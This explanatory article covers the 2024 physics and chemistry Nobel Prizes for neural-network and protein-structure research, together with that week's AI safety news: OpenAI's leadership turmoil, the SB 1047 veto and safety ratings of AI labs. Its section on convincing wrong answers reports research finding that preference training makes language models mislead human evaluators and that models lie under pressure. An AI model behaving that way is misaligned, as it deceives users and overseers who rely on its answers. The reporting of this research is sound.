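# The 2024 Nobel Prizes for AI research and the AI safety news of that week

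## What was happening in AI in the week of the prizes

Two Nobel Prizes went to artificial intelligence research on consecutive days in October 2024. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the physics prize on Tuesday 8 October in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). It went to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for work from the 1980s onward that underlies today's machine learning. On Wednesday the academy announced the chemistry prize in *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024). Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs new proteins by computer. The other half was shared by Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, whose system predicts the shapes of proteins.

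Each prize was worth 11 million Swedish kronor. Hopfield and Hinton split the physics prize evenly, receiving 5.5 million each, and Baker received 5.5 million for his half of the chemistry prize. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* lists Hassabis and Jumper at a quarter share each, or 2.75 million.

On Thursday 10 October Zvi Mowshowitz published "AI #85: AI Wins the Nobel Prize", an issue of his long weekly newsletter, in which he collects AI news and argues with the newsmakers. Mowshowitz thinks that AI more capable than humans would probably end badly unless people work hard to prevent it. His choice of stories and his judgments of them reflect that view.

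The physics prize was for neural networks, and the protein-predicting system is also a neural network. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units called nodes. Each node holds a number, and each connection has a number called a weight, which sets how strongly one node influences another. If two nodes with the values 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the third node receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and works out its own value from that. During training, the program goes through many examples, and a fixed rule, rather than a person, adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does the task well. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe and explains that a network instead learns by example, so it can handle tasks too vague for step-by-step instructions, such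 as recognising what is in a picture. The language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT are neural networks, and the largest can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. Their makers cannot simply look at those numbers to see why a model gave a particular answer, which is one source of the safety worries that filled much of the newsletter.

That week, OpenAI introduced canvas, a workspace beside the chat window for editing documents and code. Meta announced a video generator called Movie Gen but did not release it.

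### OpenAI, a year after the board crisis

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business. On 16 November of that year the board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and make the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati had told board members of her doubts about Altman's leadership, and she, the director Helen Toner and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever had begun to document his actions. Sutskever is a former student of Hinton's, and in the week of the prizes Hinton praised his part in the affair.

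The directors were reluctant to give their reasons, which seems to be why they lost the fight. Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within days.

People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2025) traced the dismissal to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. In AI #85, Mowshowitz attributed it mainly to ordinary personal and political conflict. Sutskever's later testimony, made public in 2025, supports that explanation, since his complaints were chiefly about Altman's honesty and management style. The two accounts overlap, because a board with a safety mission has to be able to believe what its chief executive tells it.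 But there is little evidence of a specific quarrel about a dangerous system.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, together with Jan Leike, one of its lead safety researchers (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Leike went to Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Murati resigned on 25 September, and two more senior executives announced their departures the same day. In the week of the prizes, Tim Brooks, who had led research on OpenAI's video model Sora, moved to Google DeepMind. By then most of OpenAI's staff had joined after the board crisis, and that growth would have changed the company's culture even if nobody had left.

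In the week of the prizes, Steven Zeitchik of the Hollywood Reporter wrote that Mira Murati had left OpenAI over safety. Her own explanation, quoted in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024), was that she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". Mowshowitz noted that Zeitchik's claim was new and came without supporting detail, and he knew of no other evidence about her motives in either direction. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said that the claim sounded like nonsense, also without elaborating. Fortune (2024), drawing on the New York Times, described a private memo in which Murati questioned Altman's management, and said that the board had partly relied on her criticism when it forced him out. That makes a lasting disagreement with Altman plausible but does not establish that it was about safety, so Zeitchik's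 claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

Better evidence that safety work was under strain came from a late September report by Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal on the launch of GPT-4o that spring. Managers had wanted to announce the model ahead of Google. The safety team worked 20-hour days and still lacked time to follow its own procedures properly, and a later analysis found that the model exceeded the company's internal limit for persuasiveness. Mowshowitz did not think GPT-4o was dangerous, and saw nothing wrong with giving it a lighter review than a more powerful model would need. But he worried that a company that compromised its safety process for a marketing win might do the same when the stakes were high.

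In AI #85, Mowshowitz discussed the claim that there are no real trade-offs between safety, research and products, and said he found it baffling. A company has limited computing power, money and staff time, and somebody must decide how many weeks to hold a product back for testing. That decision seems bound to involve a trade-off. Still, parts of the claim are easy to accept. Safety work often improves the product, and many fights that appear to be about priorities are really about personalities.

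OpenAI's finances added to the pressure. The company planned to convert into a for-profit in which Altman would hold equity for the first time. Fortune (2024) reported in September that OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion from backers including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. It closed the round in early October at $6.6 billion, without Apple, at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if the conversion failed. The company projected that its revenue would nearly triple in 2025, to $11.6 billion, and reach $25.6 billion in 2026. It was losing about $5 billion a year, not counting the stock it gave to employees. Mowshowitz thought the revenue forecast perfectly sane and the losses a reasonable business risk, but he objected that the conversion would take assets worth billions from a charity and hand them to investors. The law lets a company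 buy assets from a nonprofit at a fair price, so much of the dispute was about what control of OpenAI was worth. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, as a public benefit corporation, and Mowshowitz called it potentially the largest theft in human history.

AI #85 also opened with an apology. A week earlier, Mowshowitz had written that Joshua Achiam, the new head of alignment at OpenAI, was on record lecturing people that the risk from misaligned AI was not real. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Achiam was in fact head of *mission* alignment, which meant working across the company to keep it on course for its stated mission, and the new head of alignment research was Mia Glaese. The more serious error was about Achiam's views. After reading his other public statements, Mowshowitz concluded that Achiam did take existential risk (the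 risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future) seriously and had often corrected people who dismissed it outright.

Achiam and Mowshowitz still disagreed about a great deal. Achiam had put the chance that misaligned AI kills every human by 2032 at around one in a million. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a narrow event, since it excludes worlds where humanity is doomed by 2032 but not yet dead, but replied that nobody can be that sure of their own model of the future. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is badly wrong, one in a million is too low, unless the event would also be wildly improbable under the other models. Achiam had also written, in 2021, that the best general safety practices of other industries would be enough to build AI safely. Mowshowitz thought such practices were necessary but nowhere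 near sufficient. After seeing the fuller collection of quotations, some readers thought that the first, harsher reading had been about right.

### The veto of SB 1047

On 29 September 2024, eleven days before AI #85 came out, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the best-known attempt to make such practices compulsory in the United States. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers and let the state's attorney general sue.

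Newsom said he objected to the bill because it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He asked for something more comprehensive. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. He argued that rules for each use would burden a hospital or bank using an ordinary model, but would do little about a system dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands. They disagreed about whether the danger lies in the application or in the model itself, and a person's view of the bill depends mostly on that question.

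The blogger Scott Alexander, who had supported SB 1047, published an account of its defeat that same week. He wrote that Newsom cares mainly about his own career and that opponents with long-cultivated political influence persuaded him to veto the bill. The post describes in detail how the bill got as far as it did, but it is openly partisan, and its central claim is about Newsom's private motives. It is not enough to show that Newsom did not believe his own veto message.

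Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom had recruited to advise on what should come next, had opposed the bill, warning that it would hurt university researchers and open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. In early October she admitted that she did not know what "artificial general intelligence" means, and compared the rules she wanted to seat belts in cars. Mowshowitz respected the admission but disliked her using it as a reason to leave the whole question of very powerful systems alone. He granted that the effect of open models had been good so far, and put the chance that releasing the next generation would mostly turn out fine at over 50%. But nobody can recall published weights, and each harmless release becomes an argument for the next, so a series of good outcomes is little help in deciding where to stop.

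In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their risk management frameworks and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In Congress, a draft bill known as GAAIA proposed to block state bills on the development of AI models for three years, but not bills on their deployment. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described this as by far the most controversial part of the draft.

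### Models that give convincing wrong answers

A research story circulated that week claiming that the more sophisticated AI models become, the more likely they are to lie. It was based on *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in Nature in September 2024. They compared older and newer models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reworking information. They classed each reply as correct, wrong or avoidant (dodging the question). They also asked people to judge how hard the questions were and whether the answers were right.

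Early models often avoided answering questions. Later models, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, did this far less, but they often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could rely on the models to be right or on people to catch the mistakes. The human judges marked wrong answers as correct roughly 10 to 40% of the time.

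"Lie" is too strong a word for this, because the study did not test whether a model had the right answer available and gave another. The newer models got more questions right, but wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. Mowshowitz attributed this pattern to the way developers train chatbots, which relies partly on people rating replies and makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. A weak model's false answers look false, so raters mark them down and the model learns to say that it does not know. A stronger model can produce false answers that convince raters. These score better than "I don't know", so training makes them more likely. Mowshowitz expected the same to happen with any unwanted behaviour that raters miss often enough, so a finding about anagrams and geography is also relevant to people who worry about much more capable systems.

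Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had just isolated that mechanism in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human-preference signals, then had people check the answers under time limits. The training made the models more persuasive without making them better at the tasks. Evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. These results directly support Mowshowitz's account, at least when the person checking has little time.

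Work in 2025 separated lying from error, which the headline had run together. Richard Ren and colleagues built a test called MASK, which first asked models what they believed and then pressured them to say otherwise. This measures something like lying, and they found plenty of it. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, dealt with plain error and blamed both training and the scoring of benchmarks. Most benchmarks score an admission of ignorance no higher than a wrong answer, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. On this account, human gullibility is only part of the problem, because even an automatic grader that never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one can reward bluffing.

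### Grading the laboratories

After the California bill failed, checking AI companies' safety practices was left largely to volunteers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first ratings of six companies on 2 October 2024, and Mowshowitz covered them the following week. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI's researchers assessed how each company looks for flaws in its models, works out what could go wrong, and acts to reduce the risk. They did not test any models. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak", and gave Elon Musk's xAI a score of 0.

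SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. The ratings therefore measured disclosure at least as much as safety, and a careful but secretive company would have scored badly. Campos wanted AI companies to borrow from nuclear power and aviation, an approach that Achiam had found sufficient and Mowshowitz had not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, endorsed the ratings, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework". Mowshowitz mainly concluded from the ratings that the laboratories' employees were often well ahead of both their leaders and their companies' actual procedures.

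A year later, xAI had published a framework and the standard was stricter. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, all of SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic was again first, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere was last, with 8%; the median was 18%. Anthropic's 2024 score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, but the methods differ too much for the fall to show that it had become less careful. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" where a reader would expect a commitment. Some had weakened earlier promises without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so their figures could overrate a company that ignores its own framework and underrate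 one that does more than it writes down.

A separate set of grades for 2026 shows a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. xAI got a failing grade, though Campos had hoped it would publish something within six months and earn a better score.

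## Hopfield, Hinton and the physics prize

John Hopfield is a physicist who moved into biology. His 1958 thesis was about how light travels through crystals, and in the 1970s he studied how living things correct errors in chemical reactions. Geoffrey Hinton studied psychology and then took a doctorate in artificial intelligence. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of how simple parts combine to produce complex behaviour, Hopfield's half of the prize rested largely on one paper from 1982. The paper described a network that stores patterns and recalls them from damaged copies. Hinton and his colleagues extended this network into one that learns from examples.

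### How a Hopfield network remembers

An ordinary computer needs a stored item's address to find it, while a Hopfield network can find the item from part of its content. In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, Berloff and Laussy recount Hopfield's own example, a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should be able to produce the whole reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from a misspelling of the name.

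Every node in the network has a connection to every other node, with the same weight in both directions. Each node has the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the mathematics tidier.) Physicists already had a model like this for magnets. Each atom in a magnetic material has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet pointing up or down, and spins influence one another to point the same way or opposite ways. The energy of the whole arrangement is

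E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of node i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between nodes i and j. The sum counts each pair of nodes twice, and the ½ corrects for that. A positive weight lowers the energy when its two nodes agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ.

Hopfield started with the patterns he wanted the network to remember and chose weights that would give them low energy, whereas physicists usually start with the forces between atoms and work out which arrangements have low energy. For a single pattern, each weight is the product of the pattern's values for the two units it connects. This follows the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together.

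To recall a pattern, the network updates one node at a time. It multiplies every other node's value by the weight connecting it to the chosen node and adds up the results to get h. The node becomes +1 if h is positive, becomes −1 if h is negative, and stays as it is if h is zero. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives a short proof that this never raises the energy. An update changes the energy by −(new value − old value) × h. If the node flips, the difference between its new and old values has the same sign as h, so the energy falls. Because every flip lowers the energy and the number of possible states is finite, the network must eventually stop changing.

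Suppose a network of four nodes stores the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) and starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1, −1), in which node 2 is wrong. Node 2 receives (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3, so it switches to −1. The table shows what each pair of nodes contributes before and after node 2 switches.

| Pair of nodes | Weight | Weight × both values, before | Weight × both values, after |
|---|---|---|---|
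| 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 and 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Energy (minus the total) | | 0 | −6 |

The update restores the pattern, and the energy falls from 0 to −6. No further update changes anything. The order of updates doesn't matter here either, since nodes 1, 3 and 4 would have kept their values if the network had updated them first.

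To store several patterns, the network adds up the products from all of them and divides by the number of nodes, so every weight depends on every pattern. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 nodes stored 18 random patterns. When Dehghani flipped 28% of the values in one pattern, the network recovered it perfectly.

Recall fails when the network stores too many patterns. When the network is in one stored pattern, that pattern pushes each node towards the right value with a strength of about 1, while the other patterns add random interference. The variance of the interference is roughly the number of patterns divided by the number of nodes. At 0.138 patterns per node, the simplest estimate is that interference pushes only about one node in 280 the wrong way. But each wrong node adds to the interference at all the others, which makes more of them wrong. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund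 and Haim Sompolinsky took this feedback into account in the mid-1980s and found that recall breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per node, or about 138 patterns in a network of 1,000 nodes. This limit applies to large networks that store random patterns using Hopfield's way of setting the weights. Other methods can store more.

The network can also settle into patterns that nobody stored. The mirror image of the pattern above, (−1, +1, −1, +1), also has an energy of −6, because reversing every node leaves all the products unchanged. If a damaged copy has three wrong nodes out of four, the network will settle into the mirror image. Blends of stored patterns are another kind of false memory. If a network holds three random patterns, the state that takes the majority value at each node matches each pattern at about three-quarters of the nodes. This state has a higher energy than a true memory,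 but the network can still get stuck there.

The proof that the energy never rises requires that the weights be the same in both directions and that nodes update one at a time. If two nodes joined by a weight of −1 both start at +1 and update together, they keep switching between −1 and +1 forever. Real brain cells don't have symmetric connections. Dehghani treats the model as a demonstration that a group of cells could store memories this way, and leaves open whether any particular part of the brain does. In 1984 Hopfield showed that the method also works when nodes can take intermediate values, which answered the objection that it depended on crude on-off units.

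### The Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network can only move to states of lower energy, so it can get stuck in a poor state even when a much better one is nearby. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, who had done his doctorate under Hopfield, got round this by making the updates random. They published the resulting network, the Boltzmann machine, with David Ackley in 1985.

A node in a Boltzmann machine usually takes the value that lowers the energy but occasionally takes the other one. A number T, which acts as a temperature, sets how often this happens. In the four-node example, node 2 receives −3. A Hopfield network always switches it to −1, whereas a Boltzmann machine does so 99.8% of the time when T is 1 and 88% when T is 3. If the machine runs long enough, the probability of finding it in any state becomes proportional to exp(−E/T), a formula that Ludwig Boltzmann used in the nineteenth century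 to describe gases. The repaired pattern is then about 400 times as likely as the damaged one when T is 1, but only about seven times when T is 3.

Hinton wanted the network to interpret what it was shown as well as remember it. Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture, used the example of a line drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways. Some nodes, called visible nodes, hold the drawing. Others, called hidden nodes, stand for possible edges in three dimensions, and a low-energy state of the hidden nodes is a sensible reading of the picture. In principle a programmer could set all the weights by hand, but Hinton and Sejnowski wanted the network to find them itself. In 1983 they discovered a simple rule for this:

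change in wᵢⱼ ∝ (average of sᵢsⱼ with data) − (average of sᵢsⱼ running freely)

The first average measures how often two nodes agree while the visible nodes hold real examples. The second measures how often they agree while the machine runs with nothing fixed and produces its own patterns, which Hinton compared to dreaming. The weight between two nodes rises if they agree more often with real data than in the dreams, and falls if they agree less often. Learning stops when the averages match. Hinton found it remarkable that the difference between two averages contains all the information about the other weights needed to adjust each one. A trained machine can generate new examples of the kind it has seen.

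Learning was also very slow. Each small change to the weights requires two long simulations, one with data and one without, and each has to run until the probabilities settle. This takes longer as the weights grow during learning, because the machine is slower to move from one low-energy state to another. Hinton called Boltzmann machines a "wonderful romantic idea" that was much too slow for large networks.

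The restricted Boltzmann machine has no connections among its hidden nodes or among its visible nodes. Once the visible nodes are fixed, the hidden nodes don't affect each other, so the machine can update them all at once and settle in a single step. The dreaming phase was still slow, and in 2002 Hinton published a shortcut for it. The machine takes a real example, updates the hidden nodes, uses them to reconstruct the example, and updates the hidden nodes again. The learning rule then compares the real example with the reconstruction instead of waiting for a full dream. The shortcut is an approximation, but it worked well enough for restricted machines to form part of the system that won Netflix's competition to predict which films people would like.

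Their greatest influence was on networks with many layers. By the early 2000s researchers could train a network with a couple of hidden layers, but with five or more, the signals used to adjust the early layers became too faint. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained the layers one at a time. They treated the first two layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, used its hidden values as the data for the next machine, and so on up the stack. A standard training method then adjusted the whole network from this good starting point. In 2009 Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed showed that networks trained this way beat existing methods at recognising fragments of speech, and in 2012 Google put such a system into Android phones.

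By then, faster graphics chips and better starting weights were letting researchers skip the first stage and train deep networks directly. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Hinton built with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever in 2012, used no Boltzmann machines. Hinton called the restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes", because they helped bring about a change and then were no longer needed. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024), Hinton's former student Graham Taylor said it was debatable whether graphics chips would have brought the same change anyway, but that excitement over the 2006 work drew new students into the field.

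### Backpropagation

The standard training method was backpropagation, which developers still use to train nearly all neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. It works out how much each weight contributed to an error. In the earlier example, nodes with the values 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4 gave a total of 0.6. If that is the network's output and the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.16. Calculus shows that raising the first weight reduces the error at a rate of 0.8, and raising the second reduces it at a rate of 0.4. If the program moves each weight by a tenth of its rate, to 0.88 and −0.36, the output rises to 0.70.

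The same calculation shows how the error would change if the first node's value were different. If that value comes from an earlier layer, the program can use this result to adjust the weights that feed the node, then repeat the process backwards through every earlier layer. Training is far faster than in a Boltzmann machine because the network does not have to settle into equilibrium.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers to do things that networks without them cannot, such as recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. The official case for the prize still gives much more space to Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines than to backpropagation.

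*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) calls modern deep learning only loosely connected to those networks, though the idea of hidden nodes carried over. Dehghani describes one exact link, which involves the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, an operation called attention determines how much each earlier word should affect the next step. Under certain conditions, its formula is the same as the update rule of a much later type of Hopfield network. But a real transformer has many other parts and doesn't usually settle towards an energy minimum, so it isn't a 1982 Hopfield network.

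### Is this physics?

Many people thought the prize had gone to the wrong field. UnHerd (2024) compared it to giving the Olympic gold for the 100 metres to a cyclist. Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics* (Meyer, 2024) quoted the most popular comment on Reddit's physics forum, which called the link to physics tenuous and complained that too much "proper physics" was still waiting for a prize. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of Hinton, said in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* that it was unclear what Hinton had won for or how it had advanced physics. Hinton said "I am not a physicist" and thought it would be nice if there were a Nobel Prize in computer science.

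UnHerd also called both winners computer scientists, which is wrong about Hopfield, a former president of the American Physical Society. He also took his equations directly from physics. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) points out that the total input a Hopfield node receives corresponds to the magnetic field an atom's neighbours exert on it, and that physicists often use the network's energy formula to describe magnets. Physicists could therefore apply their existing methods to the network, which is how Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky found its capacity.

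The committee also cited uses of neural networks in physics, including helping to find the Higgs boson and to map the Milky Way with neutrinos. This is a weaker argument, because physicists depend on all sorts of software, and the people who write it are not generally considered physicists for doing so.

For Hopfield, physics is "not what you're working on, but how you're working on it". Giorgio Parisi, who won the 2021 physics prize for work on disordered systems, welcomed the award as a sign that physics was broadening. In *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), Matin Durrani of Physics World suspected that physicists would have complained about being overlooked if the pair had won the medicine prize instead. Later scholarship has mostly agreed that the work belongs in physics. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) argues that critics miss a deep and long-standing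 match between neural networks and statistical physics. *Learning About Learning* (2026) recommends the Hopfield model for undergraduate physics courses because it brings together several core ideas, though the paper notes that standard physics textbooks omit the model.

These arguments make a strong case for Hopfield, but the case for Hinton is more mixed. The Boltzmann machine was certainly built from physics, but like Hopfield's work, it has less to do with today's chatbots than backpropagation does. Backpropagation, the part of Hinton's work that matters most to current AI, is mainly an application of calculus and owes little to the physics of magnets or gases.

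Zvi Mowshowitz mostly avoided the question of whether the work was physics. He thought that since there is no Nobel Prize in computer science, an achievement this large had to be recognised under one of the existing prizes. That is a good reason to honour the work, but it more or less implies that the critics were right that physics was not the natural category for it.

### Who deserved the credit?

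The harshest attack came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work on networks for speech and language appears in the committee's background document. In a reply to *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025), an announcement on a machine-learning mailing list, he called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". His main complaint about Hopfield is that he did not credit a 1972 paper by the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, which described a network that stored patterns in its weights and could recall one when given a similar pattern. Hopfield's 1982 paper cited later work by Amari but not the 1972 paper, and Schmidhuber says Hopfield still left it out of a survey in 2007.

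It is hard to dispute that Amari had the basic idea first. *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* describes his 1972 method as mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's, but says that the Japanese and North American groups reached their results independently. If so, Hopfield failed to credit earlier work rather than plagiarizing it. The committee did cite Amari's paper and a similar one by Kaoru Nakano, but only in passing.

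Schmidhuber accepts that Hopfield added an analysis of storage capacity and an energy function for nodes that update one at a time, whereas Amari's updated all together. He says this makes little difference in practice, and for recalling patterns he may be right. But the energy function matters for a physics prize because it made the network a physics problem and drew many physicists to it. Dehghani says Hopfield combined two existing ideas, associative memory and recurrent networks (those whose nodes feed back to one another), with an energy function and a proof that the network settles. This assessment seems fair to both men. Amari responded warmly to the prize and said that physics had widened to include the laws of information.

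Stephen Grossberg, an American neural network researcher, separately claimed in a message reproduced by Aur (2024) that between 1967 and 1972 he had published the model behind Hopfield's work. Schmidhuber connects this claim to Hopfield's 1984 network with intermediate values, and notes that Michael Cohen and Grossberg had published a stability proof for such a model in 1983. Dehghani also credits them with related and more general results. This weakens Hopfield's claim to priority for the 1984 work more than for the 1982 paper.

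Schmidhuber's case against Hinton starts with research from the 1960s. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, published a way to train networks with several layers, and a few years later Amari trained hidden layers by a different method. Schmidhuber says that Hinton and Sejnowski never cited this work, and that Hinton's 2006 work also left out earlier research on training layers in advance, including a 1991 method of Schmidhuber's own. He has a personal stake, but the publication dates are easy to check. They show that Hinton did not invent deep learning, but not that he copied the Boltzmann machine's learning rule, the invention the committee put at the centre of his award.

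The dispute over backpropagation is partly a misunderstanding. Marcus thought the citation seemed to credit Hinton with inventing it, and quoted Grossberg's view that Paul Werbos deserved priority for a 1974 thesis. But the committee wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" the method, and cited Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and a later paper by Werbos. It credited the three mainly with showing, in 1986, what hidden layers could do.

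Rumelhart contributed a lot to that work, and according to Schmidhuber, Hinton has credited Rumelhart with inventing backpropagation. Rumelhart died in 2011, and the Nobel rules do not allow new awards to the dead. Sejnowski was alive, and the committee could have included him because the rules allow three winners. He helped invent the Boltzmann machine and discovered its learning rule with Hinton, who said "Terry and I" throughout that part of his Nobel lecture. Hinton's later work on restricted machines and deep networks may explain why the committee chose him and not Sejnowski, but for the Boltzmann machine itself, Sejnowski's claim looks about as good as Hinton's.

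## Hassabis, Jumper and the chemistry prize

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen won the 1972 chemistry prize for finding that an unravelled protein folds back into its original shape. This meant that the order of the amino acids must determine the shape. It should therefore have been possible to predict the shape from the order, but for nearly fifty years nobody could do so reliably.

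A protein chain has too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024) gives about 10⁴⁷ for a chain of 100 amino acids, which is roughly the number if each of the 99 links can take three positions. A computer that checked a trillion shapes a second would need more than 10²⁷ years. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis put the number for a typical protein at 10³⁰⁰. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the chain and how many positions each link can take. Real proteins fold in milliseconds, so they can't be searching at random. They move towards low energy, like a Hopfield network settling into a memory, and never visit most of the possible shapes.

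Biologists can measure a protein's shape instead, for example by firing X-rays through a crystal of it, but a single structure can take months or years. By 2024 they had identified more than 200 million protein sequences, but the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held only about 200,000.

### The prediction contest

Testing a program on structures its makers have already seen can make it look more accurate than it is. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started a blind contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). Every two years, laboratories that have just measured a structure hold it back while other groups try to predict it from the sequence.

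CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 with the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as possible, then calculates the percentage of amino acids that fall within a set distance of their measured positions. It does this for several distances, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms (Å), and averages the results. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If 50% of a chain is within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of it within 8 Å, the score is 77.5.

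On the hardest targets, which resemble no protein of known structure, the best average score was still below 40 in 2016. DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in 2018 and reached about 60. *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (Physics Today, 2024) gives that score as almost 70. In 2020 AlphaFold2 reached about 90, which the committee considers as good as an experiment because measured structures also contain errors.

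Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a median error of 0.96 Å in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 Å for the next best group. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The contest result covered only 87 targets, so they also tested the program on 3,144 protein chains whose structures were released after its training data and which had no close relatives in that data. The median error there was 1.46 Å, which is somewhat worse but low enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the contest result.

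### How AlphaFold2 works

The program first searches databases for related sequences, usually versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up. In this invented example with five species and six positions, each letter stands for an amino acid.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | **K** | L | A | **E** | V |
| B | G | **K** | I | A | **E** | V |
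| C | G | **E** | L | S | **K** | V |
| D | G | **E** | L | A | **K** | V |
| E | G | **K** | L | S | **E** | I |

Positions 2 and 5 change together. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, so they attract each other. If these positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation that gave both the same charge would make them repel each other, and a second mutation could restore the attraction. Positions that mutate together are therefore likely to be close in space, even when they are far apart along the chain.

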